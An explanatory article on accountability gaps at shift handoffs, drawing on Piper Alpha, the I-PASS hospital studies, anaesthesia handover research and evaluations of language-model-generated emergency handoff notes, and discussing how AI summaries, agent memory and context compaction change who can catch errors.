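# Accountability gaps when AI systems carry context across shift changes and handoffs

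## What a handoff transfers and how an accountability gap arises

A handoff, or handover, is the transfer of information about ongoing work, and of responsibility for it, from one person or team to another. Hospitals depend on handoffs at every shift change and whenever a patient moves from the emergency department to a ward or from an operating theatre to a recovery room. In software companies, one on-call engineer passes a half-solved outage to the next, and teams in different time zones pass whole projects to each other. The people on both sides of a handoff are often in a hurry. Interruptions and competing demands are common at hospital handoffs, according to *When teamwork is not enough* (2026), and treatment may be delayed if news of a pending test or a changed medication does not reach the incoming staff.

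For most of the history of shift work, the outgoing worker decided what to pass on. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, now do part of that job. Some write AI summaries of records, recordings or messages so that a person need not go through them all. Others run as agents, which use software tools to take actions over many steps, and they store notes for the next session or person. These tools can process far more of a patient's record than a doctor has time to read, but they also change who can catch a mistake. An accountability gap arises when the person who must answer for an error after a handoff is not the person who could have known of it and stopped it. For example, a day doctor signs an order and answers for it, but only a colleague who has gone home knows the fact that would have changed the order.

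### Information and responsibility can come apart

Responsibility tends to transfer at a single moment, such as eight o'clock or when the pager changes hands, while people pass on information in pieces before and after, and some of it never arrives. Physical control of the work can change hands at a different time from either. For example, an emergency department may send a patient up to a ward before anyone completes the formal transfer, so the ward nurses are at the bedside while another team is still formally responsible.

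The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors in the UK, treats transferring information and transferring responsibility as separate duties, and a doctor can fulfil one without the other. The GMC's *Supporting continuity of care and safe delegation* says that a doctor who finishes a shift must be confident that colleagues have the information they need for ongoing care. The doctor must also check, where practical, that a named clinician or team has taken over.

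*Am I getting an accurate picture*, a paper on assessing handovers in remote settings, lists seven ways of framing the purpose of a handover. Information processing is the most closely studied. Two others are accountability for tasks and the chance for a second person to expose a mistaken assumption.

Information can also be passed on without anyone becoming responsible for acting on it. Yao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical laboratory diagnostic stewardship as boundary infrastructure*, interviewed 46 people and reviewed 36 workflow documents at two hospitals in Shaoyang, China, to learn how laboratory results lead to clinical action. They point out that an electronic system can record that someone acknowledged a critical result without establishing that a person with the authority to act understood it and did so. The log can then look complete even though nobody is responsible for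 the next step. Their evidence is what staff told them, not a count of missed results, and it concerns laboratory systems rather than AI summaries. The same thing could plausibly happen when an incoming worker opens a summary, scrolls through it and closes it.

### Task responsibility, accountability and liability

The word "responsible" has several everyday meanings, and people arguing about AI errors often switch between them. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished these meanings, and Karin Boxer discusses his distinctions in a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*.

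Task responsibility, which Hart called role-responsibility, means having a particular job to do. Two friends on a mountaineering trip agree that one will look after the food and the other the maps. If the maps are left in the hut, it is clear whose job they were before anyone asks about fault.

Accountability means having to explain a decision or error and bear its consequences. A nurse who gave a wrong dose, for example, has to explain it to an incident review, whose members can question the nurse and order retraining. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens insists on the possibility of consequences because without it the actor is only supplying information.

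Legal liability means a court can punish someone or make them pay. Hart's example is a sea captain who gets drunk every night of a voyage and loses the ship with all aboard. A criminal court convicts him of negligence, and a civil court separately holds him liable for the lives and property lost.

The captain always maintained that the winter storms were responsible for the wreck. A storm can be responsible in the causal sense, but nobody can question or fine it. Similarly, an AI summary can cause an error, and a model can even generate a plausible explanation for a missing line, but neither can bear a consequence in Bovens's sense. His actors are individuals or organisations, which here means the doctors, the hospital and the software company.

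Responsibility for a task and accountability for it can also fall to different people. The GMC's *Delegation and referral* says that a doctor who properly delegates a task is not accountable for what the colleague does or fails to do. The doctor remains accountable for the decision to delegate, for the steps taken to keep the patient safe, and for "the instructions you give". The colleague must have an understanding of the patient, which may involve reading notes and test results. This works well enough when the instructions are in the doctor's own words. If a language model has rewritten them, it is not obvious whether the doctor is accountable for what they decided or for what the colleague read.

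### How summaries, memory and compaction select what the next person sees

A language model takes in text and generates new text a fragment at a time, each fragment a likely continuation of everything before it. To produce a summary, software gathers some records and places them in the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once, along with an instruction such as "summarize this patient for the day team". The software's settings determine which records the model receives, and the model then determines which facts from those records appear in the summary, so information is selected twice without the reader seeing either step.

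*Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull and colleagues, 2026) describes several problems with simply giving a model the system records and the outgoing worker's report and asking for a summary. The two sources may contradict each other, and event logs mix current facts with stale ones. The summary can contain statements that neither source supports, and it has no provenance, meaning a record of where each statement came from, who made it and when. A reader therefore cannot tell which statements the system records confirm and which rest on the outgoing worker's memory.

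Bishop and colleagues compared such direct summaries with a pipeline that first matched up the facts from both sources, flagged conflicts and recorded where each fact came from. They used 13 unfinished tasks from a controlled experiment in which participants worked under time pressure and interruption, then wrote a handover report. The pipeline's reports preserved about as much useful information as the direct summaries and contained substantially less misinformation. The researchers scored only the reports and nobody took over the tasks, so any benefit to an incoming worker is inferred.

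Human summaries have gaps too. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) points out that people rushing to finish a shift leave out key details, and that even a fairly thorough summary can miss a nuance that matters later. But when a person wrote the summary, colleagues can call that person and ask why something is missing.

Agent memory works over a longer span. During one session, an agent stores notes in a file or database outside the context window. In a later session, which may belong to a different user, the software loads some of those notes into the context window. A fact carries over only if the agent wrote it down and the software retrieves it when it becomes relevant. A colleague who asks the agent where a project stands gets an answer based on the facts that were both saved and retrieved.

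Compaction happens within a single long task. An agent's history of messages, commands and results grows until it threatens to fill the context window, and a shorter summary then takes its place. Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, which covers the company's Claude models, gives a second reason besides lack of space: the quality of responses declines as a conversation grows. AWS's *Compaction* page, from Amazon's cloud business, lays out the sequence for Claude models on its service:

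1. The service detects that the input has passed a set length.
2. The model generates a summary of the conversation so far.
3. The service stores that summary in a special block and the model continues from it.
4. On later requests, the service drops every message before the block.

Inspect, the testing software of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), has a compaction mode that starts by default when the history fills 90 per cent of the context window. It can warn the model to save important material to memory first, but UK AISI's *Compaction* page lists that warning as off by default. OpenAI's version of compaction produces an encrypted item that is not meant for people to interpret, so an engineer who takes over the task cannot read it to see what the agent is working from.

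Compaction shortens the text an agent works from but transfers no responsibility. Whoever assigned the task is still responsible for it, even though experiments have found that instructions can be lost during compaction. If a human handoff follows, the incoming worker may receive a summary of a summary.

### A blood thinner, a scan and a morning shift

In this invented case, an elderly man takes a blood thinner because his irregular heartbeat puts him at risk of a stroke. He falls at home, hits his head, and arrives on a ward after midnight. The night doctor orders a scan and stops the blood thinner, since another dose could make a small bleed inside the skull much worse. She decides it must stay stopped until a radiologist has read the scan. At eight she goes home, and the day doctor takes over with a summary of each patient that a language model has produced from the charts and from recordings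 of the night team's conversations.

Suppose the summary omits the hold. It mentions the fall and correctly lists the blood thinner among the man's regular medicines. The day doctor sees a patient at risk of stroke with no dose ordered for the morning, and orders one. The night doctor could have spotted the omission in seconds if she had read the summary before leaving, because she would have looked for the hold. The day doctor could have found the hold in the order history or by phoning her, but he doesn't know to look for it and has no reason to check this patient rather than the fifteen others. A pharmacist might still catch the error. If nobody does and the man bleeds, the review will start with the day doctor, whose name is on the order.

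Now suppose the summary includes the hold but also says "head scan: no bleeding", when no radiologist has yet looked at the images. That line is a fabrication, a statement that the source material does not support. The condition for restarting the drug now appears to be met, so the day doctor restarts it, as his colleague intended. This time he could have caught the error by checking the radiology system, where he would have found no scan report. The night doctor was worse placed to catch this error than the missing hold, because when she read the summary at ten to eight, she might have supposed that the result had come in since she last checked. The day doctor is blamed again, and more fairly, provided he had the time and access to check.

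This kind of gap is hardest to detect when it starts with something a person actually said. At four in the morning, a cardiologist says by phone that they could probably restart the blood thinner after breakfast. The night doctor doesn't agree to it, and they move on to other matters. The summary reads "Plan: restart blood thinner this morning". If the day doctor searches the transcript, he will find the cardiologist's words and may well take them as confirmation. Only the two people on the call know for certain that they settled nothing. The day doctor followed the plan he was given, so blame can pass to the night doctor, who may have to explain a decision she never made. Provenance would help her only if it showed who made the suggestion and that nobody with authority adopted it.

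Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is one obstacle to having the day doctor verify the summary against its sources or the patient. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* (Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues, 2026) cites experimental work in which wrong automated advice swayed professionals' judgement, and in which explanations did not reliably bring people's trust into line with the system's accuracy. That research concerned automated advice in general, so applying it to handoff summaries is an inference, though a reasonable one. A doctor who has checked two hundred summaries and found nothing wrong has some reason to check the next one less closely. The paper adds that generated clinical documents can be readable and coherent while still containing omissions and inaccuracies, so the doctor can't rely on bad writing to reveal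 an error. It uses the term "oversight asymmetry" for cases where a reviewer has to check a document but lacks the time, knowledge or authority to do it properly.

### Responsibility gaps, many hands and moral crumple zones

Philosophers and social scientists had names for nearby problems well before language models reached hospital wards. Each name fits part of the blood-thinner case.

A responsibility gap exists when no one can fairly be held responsible. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires that they know the relevant facts and can choose between alternatives. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator by supplying a manual that explains what to expect. This arrangement fails when the machine learns while in use. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that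 learns from video which terrain is easy to cross, and then falls into a hole. The operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle acted on data it had collected after landing.

The argument applies only partly to AI summaries. A summarizing model typically does not change from one patient to the next, and its maker can test how often it omits lines, even though the maker cannot predict which line it will omit from which chart. Matthias also allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling an unpredictable machine without proper warning of its dangers. Somebody can therefore usually be held responsible for something. In an accountability gap, the person who answers for the error, often the day doctor, was badly placed to prevent it.

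Matthias also considers expert review as a remedy, using the example of a program that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images where no senior pathologist is available. Requiring an expert to confirm each diagnosis would settle who is responsible, he writes, but nobody would need the program if such experts were available. The same objection applies to requiring the day doctor to read the whole record behind every summary, which would close the gap but remove most of the reason for having the summary.

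The problem of many hands arises when many people contribute to an outcome and no single contribution decides it. Thompson introduced it in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) to describe government, where so many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. The contributors to the missing hold might include a software company that chose the model, hospital staff who decided which records the model would receive, a committee that approved the layout, a night doctor who did not read the summary, and a day doctor who relied on it alone.

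In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), Thompson argues that individuals can still be responsible when many people contribute to a failure. He rejects the excuse that somebody else would have done the same, because it would clear every contributor in turn and leave no one responsible. Ignorance excuses only people who were not negligent in being ignorant. An executive who did not foresee a particular slip can still be responsible if they should have known that slips of that kind were likely. By that standard, a hospital that buys a summary tool cannot defend itself by saying that nobody could have predicted a particular omission in a particular chart. Thompson proposes naming people in advance whose job is to watch for faults in the organisation's design and to correct them or press for their correction. The problem of many hands arises from the number of contributors, but an accountability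 gap can arise between just two people when one knows the facts and the other signs off on a faulty summary of them.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) named the pattern in which blame for a system's failure falls on a person who had little control over it. Whereas a car's crumple zone protects the driver, Elish argues that a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator. One of the article's two main cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times attributed the accident mainly to human error in a front-page headline. The operators had shut off pumps that they should have left running, but the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, and the reading they relied on instead was misleading. Two days before the accident,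 a routine test had also left valves closed that should have been open. No indicator in the control room showed this, so the operators on shift the night of the accident inherited a fault that nobody had told them about.

The day doctor who restarts the blood thinner could be blamed in the same way. But Elish's concept describes blame that falls, after a failure, on someone who had little control. An accountability gap can open before anyone is blamed, and it can also involve someone who had control but doesn't have to answer for the failure. Suppose a member of the hospital's software team has noticed that the summaries tend to drop stopped medications, and no one has made it that person's job to report or fix the fault. That person could have prevented the bleed but will never have to explain it.

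## Handoffs between people: the I-PASS hospital study and the Piper Alpha disaster

Accountability gaps can occur without any software. On the night of 6 July 1988, operators on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, tried to start a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed a safety valve from it. The explosion and fires that followed killed 167 people. In a 2018 speech, Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, said the operators did not know about the valve because people had failed to pass on information at the shift handover and because the work permit system, which should have warned them anyway, was deficient.

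### What the night shift on Piper Alpha did not know

Piper Alpha separated condensate, a flammable liquid that was mostly propane, from its gas and pumped it into the oil pipeline. It had two pumps for this, one in use and one spare. On 6 July the spare, pump A, was out of service for two separate jobs. Maintenance staff had not yet started the first, which was work on the pump itself. For the second, they had removed the pump's pressure relief valve for testing and closed off the open pipe with a plate called a blind flange.

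The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005) summarises the inquiry's account of what happened next. The valve job was unfinished when the day shift ended, and the crew decided to complete it the next day rather than work overtime. The pump and valve jobs had separate permits, the forms that authorised maintenance, and neither permit mentioned the other. The supervisor suspended the valve permit and returned it to the control room without telling the operations staff the job's status. At the shift change, people discussed the pump work but not the valve work, which nobody had recorded in the control room or maintenance logs.

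That left the suspended permit as the written record of the missing valve, and the night operators were unlikely to come across it. Macleod and Richardson explain in *Piper Alpha* that staff kept suspended permits in the safety office, filed by trade rather than location, so an operator checking on pump A there would not have found all its permits together. The valve's absence was also hard to notice from the pump, because the valve belonged one floor above and about 15 metres away.

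At about 9.45 p.m. pump B stopped and would not restart. The operators knew that pump A was down for maintenance but that work on it had not begun. Macleod and Richardson think it was not unreasonable, given that information, to consider starting pump A. The inquiry concluded that the first explosion most likely came from a leak of as little as 30 kilograms of condensate through the flange. The inquiry had to rely mainly on testimony, because little physical evidence remained and none of the platform's senior managers survived.

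Accounts differ on some details. Steve Rae, an electrician who survived, said at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *The Piper Alpha and the Deepwater Horizon* (2018) that the permit was not in the correct filing tray. Rae had arrived that day, and remembered a co-worker reassuring him at the start of the shift that "there is nothing big going on tonight". The remark did not cause the explosion, since Rae worked with the drilling crew and had no part in starting the pump, but it gives an idea of how informal a handover on the platform could be.

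Occidental, which ran Piper Alpha, had a procedure that might have prevented the accident. Maintenance and operations staff were supposed to meet, inspect the work site and sign off the permit together. An operator who did this would have been standing next to the blind flange. But at shift change the operators were busy with their own handovers, so maintenance staff got into the habit of signing the permit and leaving it in the control room or the safety office. The lead operators did not discuss suspended permits when they changed over.

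The operators who started pump A therefore did not know the fact that would have stopped them, and the supervisor who knew it had finished work for the day. Cullen also examined Occidental's role. The company had no set procedure for shift handovers and did little to monitor them. It had already had a warning nine months earlier, when a rigger died on the platform after a night shift improvised during a lifting job, partly because it lacked information from the day shift. A board of inquiry investigated the death but did not examine how well the maintenance lead hands passed on their work.

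The energy secretary, John Wakeham, told Parliament that Occidental had even been fined over the rigger's death (Hansard, 1990). The company had been held to account, but the handovers stayed as they were. Wakeham summarised the underlying causes of the disaster as failures of communication and weaknesses in management control, and said that the operating company had the primary responsibility for safety. That seems right, because Occidental could have made the permits easier to find and no individual on the night shift could have done so.

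### Why the incoming worker needs to answer back

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the UK's workplace safety regulator, cites Piper Alpha in its guidance on shift handover. HSE says most accidents involving failed communication at handover have concerned planned maintenance. It divides an effective handover into preparation by the outgoing staff, an exchange between the two sides, and a cross-check by the incoming staff as they take over responsibility. It wants the exchange to be face to face, both spoken and written, with both people jointly responsible for it.

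*Safe Communication at Shift Handover* (Adamson, Lardner and Miller, 1995) explains why workers still need to talk at handover even when the log is well kept. A listener or reader has to construct a meaning from a message, and it may not be the one intended, although people tend to talk as though communication carried thoughts intact from one head to another. If both workers already have the same picture of the plant, one-way communication can be good enough. If the plant is behaving abnormally, or the incoming worker has been away for a week, their pictures differ, and the outgoing worker needs to hear how the other person has understood the message because that is the only way to discover a misunderstanding.

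The same researchers observed 15 handovers at the Grangemouth oil refinery in Scotland, which lasted between 1 and 11 minutes. The incoming operator took an active part in all but one handover, but took notes in only one. In a fifth of the handovers, the outgoing operator showed no sign of having prepared, and several handovers were interrupted by others nearby. Afterwards, every incoming operator read the earlier logs to check their understanding of recent events. The researchers saw no misunderstandings, but they could easily have missed a rare one because they watched only 15 handovers, by volunteers who knew they were being observed. They also noticed that the logbooks mostly recorded past events, with little about what might happen next.

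### The five parts of I-PASS

Hospitals have turned similar ideas into a routine that staff can learn. Amy Starmer and Christopher Landrigan, paediatricians at Boston Children's Hospital, noticed that trainee doctors learned to take a patient's history from a standard template but had nothing comparable for shift changes. They created I-PASS, whose letters stand for the parts of a handoff. Boston Children's Hospital's *I-PASS this patient to you* sets out the five parts, which are easiest to follow with a patient in mind. For the invented man with the head injury and the blood thinner, they might go as follows:

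- Illness severity: he is stable for now but needs watching.
- Patient summary: he takes a blood thinner for an irregular heartbeat, and last night he fell at home and hit his head.
- Action list: get the result of the head scan.
- Situational awareness and contingency planning: the blood thinner stays stopped until a radiologist has read the scan, and if he becomes drowsy, suspect a bleed.
- Synthesis by the receiver: the day doctor restates all this in his own words.

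The night doctor supplies the first four parts and the day doctor supplies the last, synthesis, which is a fuller form of the read-back that pilots and air traffic controllers use. Suppose the night doctor forgets to mention that she stopped the blood thinner. The day doctor then says, "So he's had a fall, we're waiting for the scan, and he carries on with his usual medicines." The night doctor hears the mistake and corrects it while both are still in the room. Synthesis brings together the two people on either side of an accountability gap while one can still help the other. But the night doctor can correct only what she knows and happens to notice. If she has the wrong diagnosis, the day doctor may repeat it back perfectly.

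### The 2014 study and its successors

Starmer, Landrigan and colleagues tested the programme at nine children's hospitals in the United States and Canada between January 2011 and May 2013. Their study, *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014), covered 10,740 admissions. Besides the mnemonic, the programme included communication training for residents, the trainee doctors who did the handoffs. Senior doctors learned to observe them and give feedback, and each hospital ran a campaign to keep the practice going. The researchers searched actively for errors instead of waiting for staff to report them. They also examined printed handoff documents, made audio recordings of the conversations and timed how residents spent their day.

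| Measure | Before I-PASS | After I-PASS |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors per 100 admissions | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable adverse events per 100 admissions | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Non-preventable adverse events per 100 admissions | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Spoken handoff, minutes per patient | 2.4 | 2.5 |

Errors fell by 23 per cent, and preventable adverse events, meaning harm from medical care caused by an error, fell by 30 per cent. The drop in preventable adverse events amounts to roughly one fewer harmed patient for every 70 admissions, if each event involved a different patient. Residents also became more likely to include each of the 14 elements specified in advance, nine in writing and five in speech. The handoffs took no longer, and residents spent about as much time with patients and families as before.

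The study compared each hospital with its own earlier record, not with hospitals that carried on as usual. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, warned that this design cannot establish that the programme caused the improvement. Anything else that made the hospitals safer during those months would have contributed to the same fall. Non-preventable harm barely changed, which is somewhat reassuring, because it should also have fallen if the later patients had been healthier or the researchers had searched less thoroughly. This does not rule out the effect of another safety project running at the same time.

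Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals. At the other three, the change could have been due to chance. I-PASS may not have worked there, or each hospital may have had too few admissions to reveal a real effect. Because the hospitals introduced receiver synthesis, the training and the supervision together, the study can't separate their effects.

A later study extended the programme to 32 hospitals, including some that treat adults and some not attached to a university, with much less money and administrative help. Boston Children's Hospital reports that adverse events fell by 47 per cent. These hospitals were interested enough to join a handoff study, yet before the programme their incoming staff gave a high-quality synthesis of what they had just heard in only 31 per cent of handoffs. Afterwards they did so in 83 per cent. The share of written handoffs that were complete rose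 from 10 to 74 per cent.

The size of the 47 per cent fall deserves some caution. This was another before-and-after comparison, and the supervising physicians who collected the data worked at the hospitals that were adopting the programme. Boston Children's Hospital discloses that Starmer and Landrigan had founded a company that helps hospitals introduce I-PASS, and that the hospital owns part of it.

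Better handoffs do not always measurably improve patients' health. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* describes a version of I-PASS for orthopaedic patients that markedly improved the structure and content of handoffs but did not notably change clinical outcomes. The study may have been too small to detect a change. Staff also used the contingency planning part less over time, perhaps because most patients recovering from orthopaedic surgery are stable and seemed to need little planning. This is understandable, but contingency planning matters most for the rare patient who gets worse.

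Synthesis seems to depend on who else is present. In a Sudanese teaching hospital, junior doctors presented their patients while more senior doctors listened. *Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit* suggests that this let people clear up points on the spot, which may have helped the incoming doctors improve their synthesis.

### Whether handoffs cause errors or catch them

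The I-PASS study and accounts of Piper Alpha both describe handoffs as dangerous because information can be lost. But a handoff also brings in someone who has not spent the past ten hours getting used to the plan. That person may question an assumption that the outgoing staff have stopped noticing.

Cullen's speech includes an example from the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which had a blowout in 2010. The crew believed that a cement plug had sealed the well. A test then gave a pressure reading of 1,400 pounds per square inch, a clear sign of failure. They dismissed it and kept testing and looking for explanations until they had convinced themselves that the plug was sound. Cullen was not describing a handover, and nobody can know whether a relief crew would have read the gauge differently, but they would at least not have spent the previous hours defending the belief that the well was sealed.

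The best data on whether handoffs do more harm than good come from anaesthesia, because long operations can outlast an anaesthetist's shift and the records show whether someone else took over. Zou, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes?*, combined 14 studies with more than a million patients. After adjustment for differences such as age and illness, patients whose anaesthetist handed over had a 44 per cent higher risk of dying or suffering serious complications in hospital. One of the larger studies, *Association Between Handover of Anesthesiology Care and 1-Year Mortality*, followed 102,156 heart surgery patients in Ontario and found a higher risk of death after a handover at 30 days and at one year.

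Thirteen of the 14 studies were retrospective, using existing records, so these results are less damning than they look. *Lack of association between intraoperative handoff of care and postoperative complications* identifies the main difficulty, which is that a long operation is more likely both to run past the end of a shift and to go badly, whoever gives the anaesthetic. Researchers adjust for the planned or actual length of surgery, but the records may not show whether an operation was always going to be long or overran because of unexpected bleeding.

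The studies' results also differ far more than chance would explain. Zou and colleagues put the inconsistency at 97.6 per cent, on a scale where zero means that chance alone could account for the differences. Some studies found no increase in risk. An average of such different results is little help in predicting the effect of a handover in any particular hospital.

The fourteenth study, HandiCAP, was a randomised trial at 12 centres in Germany between 2019 and 2021. The European Society of Anaesthesiology and Intensive Care (ESAIC) reports that researchers randomly assigned 1,817 seriously ill patients to have a complete handover of anaesthesia care during major surgery or to keep the same anaesthetist. The length or difficulty of the operation therefore did not determine who had a handover. Of the 1,772 patients analysed, 30 per cent of those with a handover died, returned to hospital or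 had a serious complication within 30 days, compared with 33 per cent of those without one. The difference was not statistically significant.

Zou and colleagues give a plausible range for the trial of 28 per cent lower odds of a bad outcome to 10 per cent higher. A small harm is still possible, but one as large as the 44 per cent in the pooled studies is hard to reconcile with this range. None of the German centres used a standardised handover protocol, so a special checklist does not explain the good result. Handovers arranged for a trial may still be calmer than those at the end of an exhausting day. An anaesthetist relieving another at the patient's side also has advantages over a ward doctor taking over fifteen patients, because the monitors are running, the surgeon is there to ask, and there is only one patient to understand.

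An overall result near zero can also combine opposite effects, since some handovers may lose a vital fact while others bring in a rested colleague who notices a problem. Counting deaths and complications cannot separate the two. One hint comes from short relief breaks, after which the first anaesthetist returns. In a study by Terekhov and colleagues of 140,754 operations at an American hospital, included in Zou and colleagues' review, these breaks were associated with about 7 per cent lower odds of death or major complications. Complete handovers showed no clear association.

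The person giving the break may have caught errors, or the first anaesthetist may have returned more alert. The records do not show which, so they are only indirect evidence that incoming workers catch errors. That idea is plausible, but it rests mostly on reasoning about how people get stuck. The case that handoffs can lose critical information is strong, while the case that more handoffs inevitably mean more deaths has been weak since HandiCAP.

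### What an AI summary could strengthen or displace

None of this research involved AI, so we can only infer how it applies to AI summaries. Software can help most with transferring information. A program that gathered every open permit for pump A, however the paper copies were filed, could have alerted the night operators to the missing valve. But its records would have had to include the suspended permit, and a model summarizing those records would have had to keep the line about the valve.

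Workers could prepare less well for a handoff even if the transfer itself improves. Many of the shift workers Adamson and colleagues describe try to work out, before they leave, what their relief will need to know. A night doctor who writes her own handoff may realise halfway through that she never followed up on a test result. If a model has already produced a neat draft, she may only skim it, and then nobody has considered the night's events from the next doctor's point of view.

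Whether a summary helps staff question the plan depends largely on how they use the time it saves. A spoken handoff of two and a half minutes per patient leaves little room for argument. Two doctors who have both read a good summary could spend those minutes on the one decision that worries them. But a hospital could also decide that the summary makes the conversation unnecessary, and lose the chance to question the plan. A less obvious risk is that a summary drawn from ten hours of notes may repeat an assumption that runs through all of them, so the newcomer starts the shift already sharing it.

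Read-back is harder to replace. Language models now write handoff notes in the I-PASS format, but a note can contain only the first four parts, because the fifth, synthesis, has to come from the receiver. Software could prompt the day doctor to type his understanding, then check it against the chart. This would catch a wrong dose if the correct one is on record, but not a misunderstanding about something the night doctor decided and never wrote down. He needs to speak to her to catch that.

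Explicit acceptance means that the incoming worker agrees to take responsibility. The joint inspection and signature on Piper Alpha would have secured this agreement, and some software teams ask the incoming engineer to state that they are taking over an outage. A summary tool could help by listing a task as handed over only after a named person has accepted it. But if staff can accept fifteen patients with one click, the click will be no better evidence of what they understood than the acknowledgements of laboratory results that Yao and colleagues describe.

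## Language-model notes for patients moving from the emergency department to a ward

When an emergency doctor admits a patient, a ward team takes over the care of someone it has usually never met, sometimes before anyone is sure of the diagnosis. Emergency staff often pass on the details verbally and in a hurry, while the plan is still changing. A language model could draft a written handoff from their existing records, and two American teams asked clinicians to judge such drafts. One team used a small model from 2023 and the other used GPT-4. Both models are far behind those in use in late 2026, so their error rates are mostly out of date, but what the clinicians were able to notice when judging the notes still matters.

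### Building the notes at a New York hospital

*Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (Hartman, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a study at an 840-bed hospital in New York City. In April 2023 the hospital began requiring a handoff note with a fixed template for patients moving from the emergency department to a ward, but informal checks over the next six months showed that the notes varied in completeness and quality. The researchers used the records of 1,500 patients admitted that spring and summer to train their system and another 100 to test it.

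The software used ordinary rules to copy test results, vital signs, medications, consultation orders and radiology findings from the record into each note. A language model wrote the parts that needed prose, such as the history of the illness, the possible diagnoses and the immediate plan. The hospital required its data to stay on its own computers, which limited the researchers to a small open model, Meta's Llama 2, with a context window of only about 3,000 words.

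The emergency notes could be longer than Llama 2's input limit, so the software had to shorten them first. It prioritised notes by type and time and removed duplicate sentences. An older and smaller language model, RoBERTa, then predicted which of the remaining sentences were likely to contribute to a handoff note. If RoBERTa scored a sentence too low, Llama 2 never received it and could not mention it.

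Llama 2 was trained on handoff notes written by the hospital's physicians. The notes varied in quality, so an informatics specialist and three senior emergency physicians first spent 200 hours correcting and annotating them.

### Why software and doctors ranked the notes differently

The researchers scored the model's notes and the physicians' original notes with automatic text measures. Three emergency physicians then reviewed the charts of 50 test patients and rated both notes for each patient on a scale of 1 to 5.

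| Measure | Model's notes | Physicians' notes |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 (automatic) | 0.322 | 0.088 |
| SCALE (automatic) | 0.691 | 0.456 |
| Usefulness | 4.04 | 4.36 |
| Completeness | 4.00 | 4.16 |
| Readability | 4.00 | 4.64 |
| Correctness | 4.52 | 4.90 |
| Patient safety | 4.06 | 4.50 |

ROUGE-2 counts the two-word sequences that a note shares with a reference note. The references here came from the same corrected set as the model's training examples. This gave the model's notes an advantage over the physicians' original notes, because the model had been trained to produce similar text.

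SCALE estimates how well the source records support the statements in a note. Physicians' notes scored poorly partly because physicians write in shorthand and jargon, and because they add things they know about the patient that are not in the source notes. The software cannot distinguish these additions from inventions. A ward doctor might find the additions the most valuable lines in the note, since they are not available anywhere else.

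### Grading the harm a note could do

To rate patient safety, Hartman and colleagues adapted a World Health Organization classification into a scale from 1 (life-threatening risk) to 5 (no identified risk). Reviewers had to assume the worst case, in which the model's note replaced the physician's unedited. When they rated usefulness, they assumed a physician would correct the draft before it went to the ward.

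No reviewer gave any note a 1, so the paper's summary reports no critical safety risks. The summary omits the ratings of 2, which the researchers describe as potentially significant. The reviewers gave the model's notes a 2 for missing information in 13 of 150 ratings and for faulty logic in 11. They never gave the physicians' notes a 2 for either problem. Since three people rated each note, the 13 ratings could have come from as few as five notes.

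In this sample, invented facts looked less dangerous than missing ones. The reviewers identified five fabrications and rated all of them as posing little or no risk.

The three reviewers also co-wrote the paper. They had designed the rules that copied data into the notes and helped correct the training examples, and the lead author worked for Abstractive Health, a vendor of clinical summaries. These ties might have inclined the reviewers to favour the model, so the lower scores they gave its notes are more convincing.

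### Asking clinicians during their shifts

Genes, Simon and colleagues (2025) tested a newer model under more realistic conditions in *Generative AI Summaries to Facilitate ED Handoff*. Between February and April 2024, GPT-4 wrote summaries in the I-PASS format for 50 patients at an emergency department in New York. Emergency clinicians judged the summaries in surveys while on shift.

The median score was 4 out of 5 for both quality and usefulness, and positive remarks were the most common kind of comment. Clinicians had safety concerns about three patients (6 per cent), but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 17 per cent. They reported six omissions of relevant medications, laboratory results or other essential details. In another eight comments, they disagreed with how the model described a patient's stability, vital signs or diagnostic work-up.

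These disagreements are hard to classify as omissions or fabrications. Suppose a patient's blood pressure and pulse are normal and the summary says "stable", but the doctor at the bedside thinks he looks worse than an hour ago. The record supports the word, but the doctor would not have used it. Illness severity is the first item in I-PASS, and a ward doctor with several new patients may use that rating to decide whom to see first.

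### Who could see what was missing

Hartman and colleagues' reviewers worked from charts after the patients had left the emergency department. They had time to read, but could find an omission only if someone had recorded the missing fact. The clinicians in Genes and colleagues' study were in the middle of a shift and probably had less time for each summary, but if they were treating the patient, they could also notice when it left out something they had seen or decided but not yet written down.

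In a later study of a related task, the raters were in a position more like the ward doctor's. Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, had 21 emergency physicians compare two one-sentence patient summaries for each of 99 visits, one written by GPT-4o and one by the treating physician, without knowing which was which. They preferred GPT-4o's summary in 50 cases and the physician's in 38, with 11 ties. They also rated GPT-4o's summaries higher on accuracy (4.18 to 3.40) and completeness (3.69 to 3.25).

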